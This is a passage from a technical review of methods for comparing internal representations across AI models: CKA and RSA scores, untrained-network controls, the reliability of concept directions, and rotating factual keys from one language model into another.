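The five groups of sentences with a shared property give a rough idea of how much scores vary with the kind of sentence. Their scores average 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A study that used only one of these kinds would typically miss the average by about 0.07, whether it had 50 sentences or 50,000. The standard error of the average over all five kinds is 0.03. This calculation treats the kinds as a random sample, although Wu and Khosla chose them to isolate particular properties.

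The most extensive test of this problem used image models. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 sets of images and tested whether pairs that are relatively similar on one set are also relatively similar on another. The correlation averaged 0.76 across all combinations of sets, with a standard deviation of 0.12. It was higher between sets of the same type, such as two collections of everyday objects, and low when aircraft or medical images were compared with almost any other set. Within a single large collection, 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate CKA accurately. Beyond that number, more images of the same type add almost nothing, but images of a different type could change which models look most similar.

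Agreement also varies between sentences within one kind of text. Saha and colleagues scored single sentences by how closely the models' rotated vectors matched. Plain descriptions of everyday scenes, such as someone sitting in a chair, scored highest, while technical statements, fragments and leftovers from web pages scored lowest. The best single predictor of a sentence's score was how probable the sentence is as English, but the relation was weak (partial correlation 0.19).

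Wu and Khosla found higher RSA on web text than on a set of mostly six-word sentences from a brain-imaging study. This can fit with the result above because the two measures capture different kinds of agreement. Models may place a fragment of a web page in different positions and still agree that it is far from everything else, which raises RSA. Mixed text contains many such easy distinctions, so a high RSA on it is compatible with weak agreement about any particular sentence.

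## Sixteen language models on reasoning problems, with untrained controls

Wu and Khosla's models agreed to some extent even on lists of invented words. Untrained networks allow a stricter test, because their weights are random and they have learned nothing. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models with each other on reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison using the same architectures with random weights. The average CKA between models was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike, the opposite of what they take the Platonic hypothesis to imply.

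### Models, problems and layers

The study covers 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most results come from a core group of 14 models with at most 14 billion parameters each, which form 91 pairs, ten of them within a family. Each model answered 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). The vector for each problem comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any text.

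Agreement was higher on problems that most models failed. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The overall gap was 0.067, but it varied by subject. It was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for everyday situations and −0.122 in mathematics. These four gaps average only 0.02, so much of the overall gap may arise because the hard and easy problems come from different mixes of benchmarks.

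Usama and Chang grouped the problems by the exact number of models that solved them and found high agreement at both ends of the range. The groups at the ends are also the smallest, with 24 problems that no model solved and five that all solved, compared with 90 in the largest group. Uncorrected CKA is inflated in small samples, and this alone could produce the pattern.

The two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, serve as a check on scale. The average gap with them was 0.062. If this average covers all 16 models, 91 of its 120 pairs are the same as before because they include neither large model. If it covers only the two large models, it comes from a single pair.

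Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this "decision" layer and 0.274 after it. They infer that models process problems similarly but produce answers differently. The name "decision" is somewhat misleading, since a classifier could detect that a question is hard long before the model has computed an answer. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

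### Does the shared information affect the answers?

*Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models* found, on a synthetic language task, that models with similar representations do not always make similar predictions. Usama and Chang tested whether the information that models share affects their answers.

The paper trained a linear classifier on one model's vectors to predict that model's success, then applied it to another model's vectors. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. A classifier that only recognised the benchmark might be just as accurate. The paper also doesn't explain how a classifier trained on one model's coordinates can work on another's.

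They then removed from each vector the directions that best predicted success, and counted how many answers changed. The test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved, or 70 answers in total, so the rate of 1.5 per cent corresponds to about one changed answer. In a larger test on eight models, with 60 to 100 problems each, the rate was 5.5 per cent.

Usama and Chang call the shared information "epiphenomenal", meaning present but without much effect, but the ablation supports a narrower conclusion. It removed a signal about whether the model will succeed, which a model may not need in order to answer, and left most of the structure that CKA measures. It used only problems that the tested models solved, and the paper reports no comparison with removing the same number of random directions.

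### What an untrained control tests

Any input property that affects both models counts as agreement when the comparison is a shuffled baseline. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), for example, used the gap between matched and shuffled translations to measure shared meaning, but two models that encoded only sentence length would also show a gap.

An untrained control uses the same inputs as the trained model but has no learned weights, so any agreement that remains comes from the architecture and the input. But because the control keeps the tokenizer, which developers build from text, it doesn't remove all learning.

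Untrained models can agree because each one places prompts that share many words close together. With small random weights, attention is spread almost evenly, so the last token receives roughly an average of the vectors of all earlier tokens. Those vectors are random, but within a model, each word has the same one in every prompt, so prompts with many words in common produce similar averages. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves the related result that, as a random attention network gets wider and has more attention heads, its similarities between inputs approach fixed values that depend on the architecture and not on the particular random weights. Under one way of scaling attention, the layer does little more than average its inputs. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) questions whether the limit of many heads describes realistic attention.

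Usama and Chang offer a similar explanation for the higher agreement on hard problems. In the six models they tested, attention was more diffuse on harder problems, and they suggest that this makes representations more alike. Their evidence is a moderate correlation, and longer prompts could also make attention more diffuse.

### How firm is the comparison?

The untrained control uses all 14 core architectures and all 800 problems, so its models and contexts match those of the trained comparison. Usama and Chang do not report how many random starts they used per architecture, how they drew the weights, or which layers enter the two averages. The choice of layers matters because the trained models reached a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers, above the untrained 0.864. If the trained average of 0.612 includes late layers, trained models may agree more than untrained ones in the middle layers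 but diverge near the output.

A second baseline, CKA at the embedding layer before any attention, was 0.000, which Usama and Chang attribute to the models' different tokenizers. But uncorrected CKA is almost never exactly zero, even for noise. A likelier explanation is that all prompts end with the same token, so every problem has the same vector at that layer. Subtracting the mean then leaves only zeros, which makes CKA undefined.

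The scores are also not debiased. For pure noise with 4,096 coordinates and 800 contexts, ordinary CKA is about 0.84, close to the untrained score. Usama and Chang cite Murphy and colleagues on this bias and rely on mean-centring to reduce it, but ordinary CKA already includes mean-centring. The bias probably raises the untrained models' scores more than the trained models', because random vectors spread their variance over many directions. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses debiased CKA because of this bias in its comparisons, which include small sets of reasoning problems.

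However, bias can't explain the whole result, because mutual kNN was also higher for untrained models (0.592 against 0.435), and its chance level with five neighbours is only 0.006. This is the best evidence for Usama and Chang's conclusion, provided the layers match. The choice of models is a lesser concern. The reported margins of about 0.01 are probably too small to include the uncertainty it adds, but a CKA gap of 0.25 would likely remain after resampling the 14 models.

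### A few dominant directions

Untrained models could also have a high CKA because they share very little, if that little makes up a large part of the variance. Suppose two models have one direction in common, for example one that orders prompts by length, with a share p of each model's variance. The remaining variance is spread evenly over r directions that are unrelated between the models. With many contexts,

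$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2/r}$$

If p is 0.2 and r is 100, CKA is 0.86, although four fifths of the variance is not shared. Debiasing would not lower this score, because the agreement on the one direction is real. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) showed the same weakness in trained networks. It deleted a layer's directions one by one, starting with the smallest, and had to delete almost all of them before the CKA distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two random seeds.

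The four benchmarks are an obvious source of such directions, because their questions differ in format and length. But differences between benchmarks can't explain the mutual kNN score. Two models that agreed only on which benchmark a problem came from would share about 2.5 per cent of their five nearest neighbours, not 59 per cent. Shared words and finer differences in length are more plausible causes of the score.

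In trained models, dominant directions can have the opposite effect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B with the encoder of FLAN-T5 and found a CKA of about 0.81 without training and 0.014 with it. Mutual kNN instead rose with training, from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low trained CKA to a few coordinates with very large values. However, the sample contained at most 48 words. With so few inputs, unrelated noise of this width would have a CKA above 0.9, and two models each dominated by a single, unrelated direction would score about 0.02. Both CKA values could therefore be close to what chance produces.

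### Other untrained controls

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control with debiased CKA in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* and got the opposite result. They wanted to know whether high similarity can prove that one model is a copy of another. They used seven language models, including four from Usama and Chang's core group, and 200 TruthfulQA questions as inputs, again taking the last token's vector.

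| Study | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, 14 models | CKA, uncorrected | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Usama and Chang, 14 models | Mutual kNN | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Tang and colleagues, 7 models | CKA, debiased | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, 2 models | CKA, uncorrected | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, 2 models | Mutual kNN | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

Debiasing may explain much of the reversal, but the two larger studies also used different questions and probably different layers. Tang and colleagues used a single benchmark, so their models could not score highly by distinguishing between benchmarks. A score of 0.46 for untrained models after debiasing is still substantial. Both studies therefore support Usama and Chang's more modest claim that part of the agreement between language models comes from architecture and input.

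Results for vision models vary just as widely. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found almost no agreement between untrained encoders, with scores below 0.01 on a hybrid of CKA and mutual kNN. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) found that untrained vision models from different families shared about 54 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 35 per cent for language models.

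In the same study, neighbour overlap before training predicted overlap after training with a correlation of 0.91 across 42 pairs of text-model families. But training also changed the neighbourhoods considerably, and a trained language model shared only 20 to 40 per cent of its neighbours with untrained versions. Two models can therefore agree both before and after training, but about different things. For example, they might group prompts by common words at first and by subject later. Much of their agreement after training could then be learned, even if their total score was lower than before.

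The comparison also does not test convergence among trained models. Agreement could fall early in training, as models lose the similarity due to their architectures, and then rise with capability.

### A fair untrained control

A control that could settle the disagreement would work as follows.

1. Give every trained model an untrained twin with the same architecture and tokenizer, and report how the weights were drawn. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does this for four models, with normally distributed weights and a standard deviation of 0.02.
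2. Draw several random seeds for each architecture.
3. Run the same prompts through both versions, and take the vectors from the same token and the same layers.
4. Report debiased CKA and mutual kNN at each depth, within each benchmark as well as overall.
5. Subtract the untrained score from the trained score for each pair of architectures, and resample whole architectures, or whole families, to find the uncertainty of the average difference.

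Several seeds are needed because real networks are far from the theoretical limit where random weights stop mattering. In *To Align or Not To Align*, neighbour overlap between random starts within a language-model family ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) uses a suitable design for trained models, with ten seeds per training objective and intervals calculated by leaving out one whole model at a time.

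The subtraction in step 5 treats learned agreement as an addition to the initial agreement, but training may have replaced the initial agreement instead. Comparing trained models with untrained ones would help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose two trained models have an RSA of 0.6 with each other, and each correlates at 0.3 with the distances in an untrained model. Holding the untrained distances constant gives a partial correlation of (0.6 − 0.3²)/(1 − 0.3²), or 0.56. Nearly all the trained agreement would then be independent of that untrained model's distances, even if untrained models agreed with each other at 0.86. Usama and Chang report scores among trained models and among untrained models, but not between the two groups.

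## Concept directions: how many contrast pairs and how many concepts

RSA and CKA compare how two models arrange a whole set of inputs, so a high score doesn't show whether the models represent a particular property, such as negation or honesty, in a similar way. To study single properties, researchers compare concept directions, which they estimate from contrasts like the altered sentences in Wu and Khosla's study. These comparisons depend on two more samples, the contrasts that define each concept and the concepts themselves.

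### From contrasts to a table of concepts

The usual estimate is a difference of means. Henry (2026), in *Three Ideas and a Black Box*, illustrates it with the concept of credibility. One version of a passage cites the 10 to 15 years that vaccine development takes, and the other says it is common sense that it takes years. A model reads both, and the researcher subtracts one last-token vector from the other. With n such contrasts, the estimated direction is

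$$\hat d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i^+)-h(x_i^-)\big)$$

where h is the model's vector at the chosen layer and x⁺ and x⁻ are the two versions.

Each model has its own coordinates, so the negation direction in Llama can't be compared directly with the one in Mistral. One solution is to fit a map between the models. Huang, Huang and colleagues use a linear transformation in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*. Another solution, which needs no map, is to compute the cosine between every two concept directions within each model and then correlate the two models' tables of similarities. For K concepts, each table has K(K − 1)/2 entries. This is RSA with concepts in place of contexts. The tables will agree if, for example, both models place credibility near formality and far from sarcasm.

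### Seventeen concepts and 1,036 concepts

James Henry, a security consultant and independent interpretability researcher, has studied concept directions in unusually many models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used 29 base models and 17 concepts, with 250 contrasts for nearly every concept. Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between the contrasted passages by 66 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for a random direction. A follow-up on 28 models from eight families, summarised in *Causally Active, Not Decorative* (Henry, 2026), tested whether these directions affect the models' processing.

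In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) compares models mainly by the depth at which concepts form. Models tend to form the concepts in a similar order from early to late layers, but the agreement is moderate (median rank correlation 0.40). Henry leaves the alignment of directions across architectures to later work. Any such comparison would have to match layers carefully, because a concept's direction changes a great deal within one model. The average cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of the region where a concept forms was only 0.285.

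Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison of the directions themselves in *From Stories to Features*. They defined 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety, each with an opposite, such as compassion and cruelty. Two language models wrote 1,000 matched pairs of stories for each concept, in five languages and ten genres, for about $500 in total. The researchers extracted directions from Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and compared the directions across the three instruction-tuned models at matching depths.

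Each model's table has 536,130 similarities. For a typical concept, the list of its similarities to the other 1,035 concepts correlated at 0.987 between models. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that, for broad questions about which concepts lie near each other, one of the three models can stand in for the others, so cross-model validation is unnecessary. This is strong evidence that these three models agree, but three pairs are too few to infer much about a fourth model. The models are also about the same size, so the comparison provides no evidence about convergence.

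### How many contrasts a direction needs

Each contrast gives the true direction d plus an error from everything else that differs between the two passages. If the errors are independent with covariance Σ, their average over n contrasts has an expected squared length of tr Σ/n, where tr Σ is the total variance over all coordinates. Two estimates from separate sets of n contrasts share d but not their errors. Their dot product is therefore about ‖d‖², while each has a squared length of about ‖d‖² + tr Σ/n. Their cosine is then

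$$r\approx\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/n}=\frac{n}{n+c},\qquad c=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

This r is the reliability of the direction. The noise ratio c is the number of contrasts at which two estimates agree at 0.50. If c is 20, reliability is 0.50 with 20 contrasts, 0.83 with 100 and 0.95 with 400. The approximation works best when the errors are spread over many directions.

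The story data fit this formula closely. With eight stories drawn separately for each side of a concept, two estimates agreed at 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. This implies a noise ratio between 9 and 12.5, from which the formula predicts agreement of 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories, the same range that Scherbakov and colleagues measured. When they kept each story with its matched opposite, agreement reached 0.988 to 0.990 with 250 pairs, which implies a noise ratio of about 3. Matching seems to remove roughly three quarters of the noise, presumably because the two stories share a premise and characters, whose effects cancel in the subtraction.

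Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured the reliability of a sentiment direction in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each contrast is a pair of messages about the same topic, one expressing pleasure and the other annoyance. The last two columns below give the results of applying the formula to the published agreement between halves.

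| Contrasts | Pairs per half | Agreement between halves | Implied noise ratio | Pairs needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherbakov and colleagues, three models | 500 | 0.994–0.995 | 2.5–3 | 48–57 |
| Henry, seven models | 125 | 0.97 | 3.9 | 73 |
| Henry, Gemma-2-2B | 125 | 0.76 | 39 | 750 |
| Said and colleagues, English | about 30 | 0.74–0.87 | 4.5–11 | 85–200 |
| Said and colleagues, Hausa | about 30 | 0.59–0.76 | 9–21 | 180–400 |
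| Said and colleagues, Yoruba | about 30 | 0.10–0.40 | 45–270 | 860–5,100 |

The number of contrasts needed therefore varies. With the same 250 passages, Henry's estimates were precise in seven models but much noisier in Gemma-2-2B, and Henry treats the results for the Gemma family as unreliable. The rows also differ in ways other than language and model. For example, the story vectors are averages over hundreds of tokens, while the vectors in the other rows come from the last token of a short passage.

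Said and colleagues used four contrasts on each topic and kept all four in the same half. If both halves had contained the same topics, quirks of those topics would have raised the agreement between the halves. For the same reason, the numbers in the last column apply only if the additional contrasts cover new topics.

The required number also varies between concepts. The egoism-altruism and truthfulness-lying directions were among the slowest to stabilise in the story data, probably because stories about the two sides use similar words. Concepts stabilised in nearly the same order in all three models (average correlation 0.94), and a pilot with eight stories per side predicted that order fairly well.

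A direction can classify texts accurately and still be unreliable, because many different directions can each contain enough of the signal. With eight stories per side, a direction typically ranked a new story about the concept above a story about its opposite 81 to 93 per cent of the time, although two such directions agreed at less than 0.5. In one model's Yoruba representations, Said and colleagues found an agreement of 0.10 between halves, while a classifier at the same layer was right 62.5 per cent of the time.

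### How noise lowers measured agreement

Suppose two models' true directions for a concept have a cosine of ρ after the best rotation between the models, and each model reads its own set of contrasts. The measured cosine is then about

$$\rho\,\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}$$

With reliabilities of 0.5, two models with exactly the same concept score only 0.5. To correct for this, one splits each model's contrasts into halves and measures the agreement between them, $r_{\text{half}}$. The reliability of the full set follows from the Spearman–Brown formula,

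$$r=\frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

and dividing the measured cosine by √(r_A r_B) gives an estimate of ρ. For Gemma-2-2B, agreement of 0.76 between halves means a reliability of 0.86 for all 250 contrasts.

Noise affects tables of similarities differently. It shrinks the similarity of concepts a and b to about √(r_a r_b) times its true value. If all concepts are equally reliable, every entry shrinks by the same factor, which leaves the correlation unchanged. But noise also adds random scatter to each entry, and this lowers the correlation. The following figures assume two identical models given separate contrasts, with c = 20, noise spread evenly over 50 directions, and true similarities with a standard deviation of 0.2.

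| Contrasts per concept | Reliability of each direction | Correlation between the two tables |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Unequal reliability can instead raise the correlation. If the same concepts are noisy in both models, their similarities shrink towards zero in both tables, which creates a shared pattern. This is a realistic risk in small studies, because the ranking of concepts by reliability was nearly the same in all three story models. With 1,000 stories per side, the effect is negligible.

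A correction for tables can use the halves directly. Build one table from each half of the contrasts, A₁ and A₂ for one model and B₁ and B₂ for the other, and compute

$$\frac{\operatorname{corr}(A_1,B_2)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{corr}(A_1,A_2)\,\operatorname{corr}(B_1,B_2)}}$$

If the correlation between the models is 0.60 and the correlations within them are 0.80 and 0.70, the corrected value is 0.80. When the within-model correlations are low, the corrected value becomes unstable and can exceed 1, so collecting more contrasts is better than relying on the correction.

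Noise also complicates comparisons between concepts and single inputs. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) rotated models' representations onto each other and measured whether the step from one concept to another points the same way in both. For pairs of language models, the similarity was 0.91 for steps between concepts and 0.73 for steps between single inputs. It was near zero for untrained networks. Averaging over inputs removes noise, which would raise the concept score even if models agreed no more about concepts than about individual inputs.

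### When all models read the same passages

The corrected correlation compares A₁ with B₂, so it never uses the same contrasts for both models. Most studies give every model the same passages, which can make a concept look shared when it isn't.

For an extreme case, divide 40 random sentences into two groups of 20 and subtract one group's average from the other's. The resulting direction represents no concept, and directions from separate halves would have a cosine of about zero. Yet two models that represent these 40 sentences similarly will agree closely on the direction once they are rotated onto each other. In general, if a share s of the passage errors is common to both models and the models have the same noise ratio, the measured cosine is about

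$$\frac{\rho+s\,c/n}{1+c/n}$$

The table uses c = 20 and s = 0.8.

| Contrasts | Concept not shared, same passages | Concept fully shared, same passages | Concept fully shared, separate passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With 20 contrasts, models that share nothing about the concept score 0.40 when both use the same passages. This is almost as high as the score for models that have identical concepts but use separate passages. Repeating the comparison with no contrasts shared between the models would distinguish the two cases, because the score for models that share nothing about the concept would fall to zero.

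Such shared errors also appear in real data. Said and colleagues translated their Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the directions from the original and back-translated texts within each model. In all 15 comparisons, the agreement was higher than the reliabilities would allow if the errors were independent, probably because the two versions have the same content and therefore the same quirks.

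Using more contrasts averages out accidental differences between the positive and negative passages, but not systematic ones. If the positive passages are always longer, length is part of the direction however many passages there are, and directions computed from separate halves of the data will agree on it. Said and colleagues found a layer in one model's Yoruba representations where the halves agreed at 0.94, but the direction was almost identical to one that separated long messages from short ones (cosine 0.997). They therefore excluded layers where this overlap was 0.15 or more.

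Labelling errors can go unnoticed for the same reason. Henry found that about 72 per cent of the contrasts for one concept, exfiltration (smuggling data out of a system), had their positive and negative labels swapped. If the swaps were random, the average contrast would point in the opposite direction, at 44 per cent of its correct length. With a noise ratio of 3.9, two halves of 125 contrasts each would still agree at about 0.84. Every model's direction is computed from the same labels, so comparing models would not reveal the error either.

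Human reviewers also found that many of the negative passages for moral valence, causation and deception express the opposite of the concept instead of leaving it out. The moral valence direction, for example, separates good from bad rather than morally loaded passages from neutral ones. Henry corrected the exfiltration labels and advises against interpreting the other three concepts by their names.

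Who writes the passages also affects the results systematically. Language models wrote all of Henry's contrasts, and Henry acknowledges that the directions could be similar because of how such models phrase a distinction. A test with human-written contrasts is planned but has not been run.

In the story data, directions from one author's stories had a cosine of about 0.87 with directions from the other's, although noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.994. If each direction consists of a part common to both authors and an unrelated part specific to its own author, the author-specific part makes up about 13 per cent of its squared length. All the models in the cross-model comparison read stories by both authors, so their directions could share these author-specific parts. A stricter test would compare one model's directions from the first author's stories with another model's directions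 from the second's.

Vocabulary could also produce similar tables. Word frequencies alone can separate the two sides of most concepts in the English stories. For ten concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns and estimated the directions again. Eight of the new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, but one fell to 0.78. This is good evidence that most directions don't depend on a few words, though the remaining vocabulary could still affect agreement between models.

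*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) used a more direct control. Relations between concepts matched more closely across language models when the concepts appeared in real contexts than in scrambled ones. They also matched more closely among language models than between language models and older word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector. The gap grew in later layers. For concept directions, researchers could build another table from word counts and check how much agreement between the models remains when they hold that table constant.

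### How many concepts

A few concept directions provide little evidence, even if they are estimated perfectly. Like the scores for model pairs, the similarities between directions are not independent.

A relabelling test takes this into account. It keeps the first model's table fixed, reassigns the concept names in the second model's table so that whole rows and columns move together, and recomputes the correlation. The p-value is the share of all relabellings, including the original labelling, that give a correlation at least as high as the original. The number of concepts limits how small the p-value can be.

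| Concepts | Similarities | Relabellings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 | 0.0002 |
| 17 | 136 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

A table of McCann's three steering concepts could therefore never reach the usual 0.05 threshold. A table of four concepts can reach it only if the original labelling beats all 23 others. Shuffling the six similarities individually would give 720 arrangements and a smallest p-value of 0.001, but it would overstate the evidence by treating the similarities as independent.

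Groups of related concepts weaken the test further. Suppose the four concepts are joy, pride, fear and anger, and both models only separate the two pleasant emotions from the two unpleasant ones. Eight of the 24 relabellings preserve this grouping, so the p-value can't fall below 0.33.

Adding models can lower the p-value. With three models and four concepts, relabelling two of the tables separately gives 576 combinations and a smallest possible p-value of 0.002. A p-value that low would be better evidence that the three models agree on those four concepts, but it would not show whether they agree on a fifth. To estimate how far a result extends to other concepts, researchers have to resample concepts or leave out one at a time, along with all its similarities, as they would with models.

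Large sets of concepts also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. In Qwen3-8B, the direction from coldness to warmth had a cosine of 0.94 with the direction from indifference to empathy. Across all 1,036 directions, four dimensions accounted for half of the total squared length and six for 64 per cent. The largest, which roughly separates good from bad, contributed 23 to 25 per cent in each of the three models, and the first six matched closely between models. Much of the 0.987 agreement may therefore come from a few broad distinctions. Removing these six dimensions from every model and comparing what is left would test agreement on finer distinctions.

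The order of a concept's two sides also affects the score. Reversing "honesty versus deception" changes the sign of all its similarities to other concepts in every model. Suppose that, when the good side always comes first, the similarities in two models average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15 and vary independently between the models. The two models' tables of similarities then have a correlation of zero. If half of a large set of concepts have the bad side first, many similarities turn negative in both tables and the correlation rises to about 0.8, even though the models still agree only that the good sides of different concepts are similar. The story concepts include both orders, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with the good side first wherever a concept has one.

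The choice of concepts also limits the conclusion. All 1,036 concern safety and alignment, and many are attitudes or character traits. Agreement was lower for concepts about procedure, such as finding an exact solution instead of an approximate one (0.87), and it could differ again for grammatical concepts such as negation and plurality, which Henry included. About 60 matched pairs give the typical story concept a reliability of 0.95, so most of the 1,000 pairs per concept add little precision. The same number of stories would provide more evidence about whether models share concepts in general if they covered other kinds of concept or came from more authors.

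## Moving one model's internal states into another

A high similarity score shows that two models arrange inputs or concepts alike, but not that either could use the other's vectors. Researchers can test whether one model can use another's vectors by converting an internal state from one and inserting it into the other mid-computation. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for factual recall and found that a rotation and one scaling factor are often enough to convert the state.

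### "France" in place of "Germany"

When a language model completes a factual prompt, its early and middle layers build a representation of the subject at the subject's last token. Later layers use this representation, which Cheng and colleagues call a key, to retrieve the answer from the weights. The researchers give a recipient model the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin". They take a donor model's vector at the word "France", convert it, and substitute it for the recipient's vector at "Germany" in one layer. The recipient's remaining layers then run as usual, and the transfer succeeds if the recipient generates "Paris".

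The conversion is

$$\hat z_B=\mu_B+s\,R\,(z_A-\mu_A),\qquad s=\frac{\lVert Z_B\rVert_F}{\lVert Z_A\rVert_F}$$

where $z_A$ is the donor's key, the μ's are the two models' average keys and R is the Procrustes rotation. The Z's are the tables of centred keys, so s matches the overall spread of the two models. A direct calculation gives R and s, without any training.

Cheng and colleagues tested 20 of the 132 possible ordered pairs among 12 base models, which come from eight families and have 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The contexts are 8,800 facts in 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, they kept the facts that both models recall and divided them by subject into three sets. They fitted the map on the first set, which had fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers on the second and measured accuracy on the third.

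A rotation must be tested on new subjects because, with 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers and can partly fit unrelated states. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, similarity after the best rotation was 0.77 for correctly matched words and 0.40 for shuffled ones. The rotation fitted to shuffled words had no useful effect on words outside the fitting set.

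Across the 20 pairs, the rotated key produced the donor's answer in a median of 41 per cent of swaps (range 34 to 46). Swapping in the recipient's own key for "France" succeeded in a median of 55 per cent (range 44 to 65), which is a practical ceiling for the method. This ceiling is well below 100 per cent, probably because the swap changes only one vector and leaves other traces of "Germany" in place. In individual pairs, the rotated key reached 60 to 93 per cent of that pair's ceiling. The controls, which included random and shuffled rotations, never exceeded 2.2 per cent.

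More flexible maps rarely did better. The table counts the pairs in which each alternative differed significantly from the rotation.

| Alternative map | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after evening out the variances | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |

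Ridge regression fits an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large weights, which makes the converted vectors too short. The least-squares scale also shortens them, by 30 per cent if the similarity after rotation is 0.7. Once Cheng and colleagues restored the length, ridge regression was about as good as the rotation, so much of the rotation's advantage comes from preserving length. The comparison shows that a rotation is enough for this task, but it doesn't establish that the models differ by exactly a rotation.

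### Which pairs the result covers

Nine of the 20 pairs combine two models from one family. Their median is 43 per cent, against 40 per cent for the other 11, so a common developer hardly helps. But most of the evidence that states can be moved between models from different developers involves Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in ten of the 11 cross-family pairs and 12 of the 20 overall. Mistral, DeepSeek, Falcon, Granite and GLM models each appear in one pair, always with Llama-3.1-8B. The median stays at 41 per cent without Llama-3.1-8B, but only one of the remaining eight pairs crosses families.

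Chained rotations make this less of a problem. Rotating from model A to B and then from B to C retained a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. If B shared one part of its keys with A and a different part with C, the chained rotation should have lost more accuracy.

These pairs show no sign that transfer improves with size. In three cases, the same recipient received keys from a smaller and a larger donor of one family, and the smaller donor did better each time. With Llama-3.1-8B as the recipient, for example, Gemma-2-9B reached 41 per cent and Gemma-2-27B reached 35 per cent. The test facts differ between pairs, so this is only weak evidence against convergence.

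Cheng and colleagues also reduced each model's keys to their 256 strongest directions, and the rotation kept a median of 74 per cent of its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a sixteenth of the dimensions accounts for most of the effect.

A further test used facts that a recipient model stores but fails to recall, which Cheng and colleagues call dark memories. A rotated donor key recovered 18 per cent of them, and EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026) reports that the controls recovered 1.1 per cent or less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a recipient can fail to recall knowledge in its weights because its own key is ineffective.

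Alternatively, the donor's vector may already contain the answer. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" comes before the country, so a model could begin to work out "Paris" while processing "France". The recipient would then only have to read the answer out. This would affect the main result as well. Researchers could test for it by taking the donor's vector from a sentence about French wine, or by prompting the recipient for facts that the donor can't produce.

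### What a working transfer adds to a similarity score

In an earlier example, two models had a CKA of 0.86 but shared only one direction. A rotation fitted to those models would align that direction and leave the rest arbitrary, so the recipient model could not distinguish a converted vector for France from one for Spain. A transfer succeeds only if the converted vector identifies one subject among many, in a form the recipient's later layers can use.

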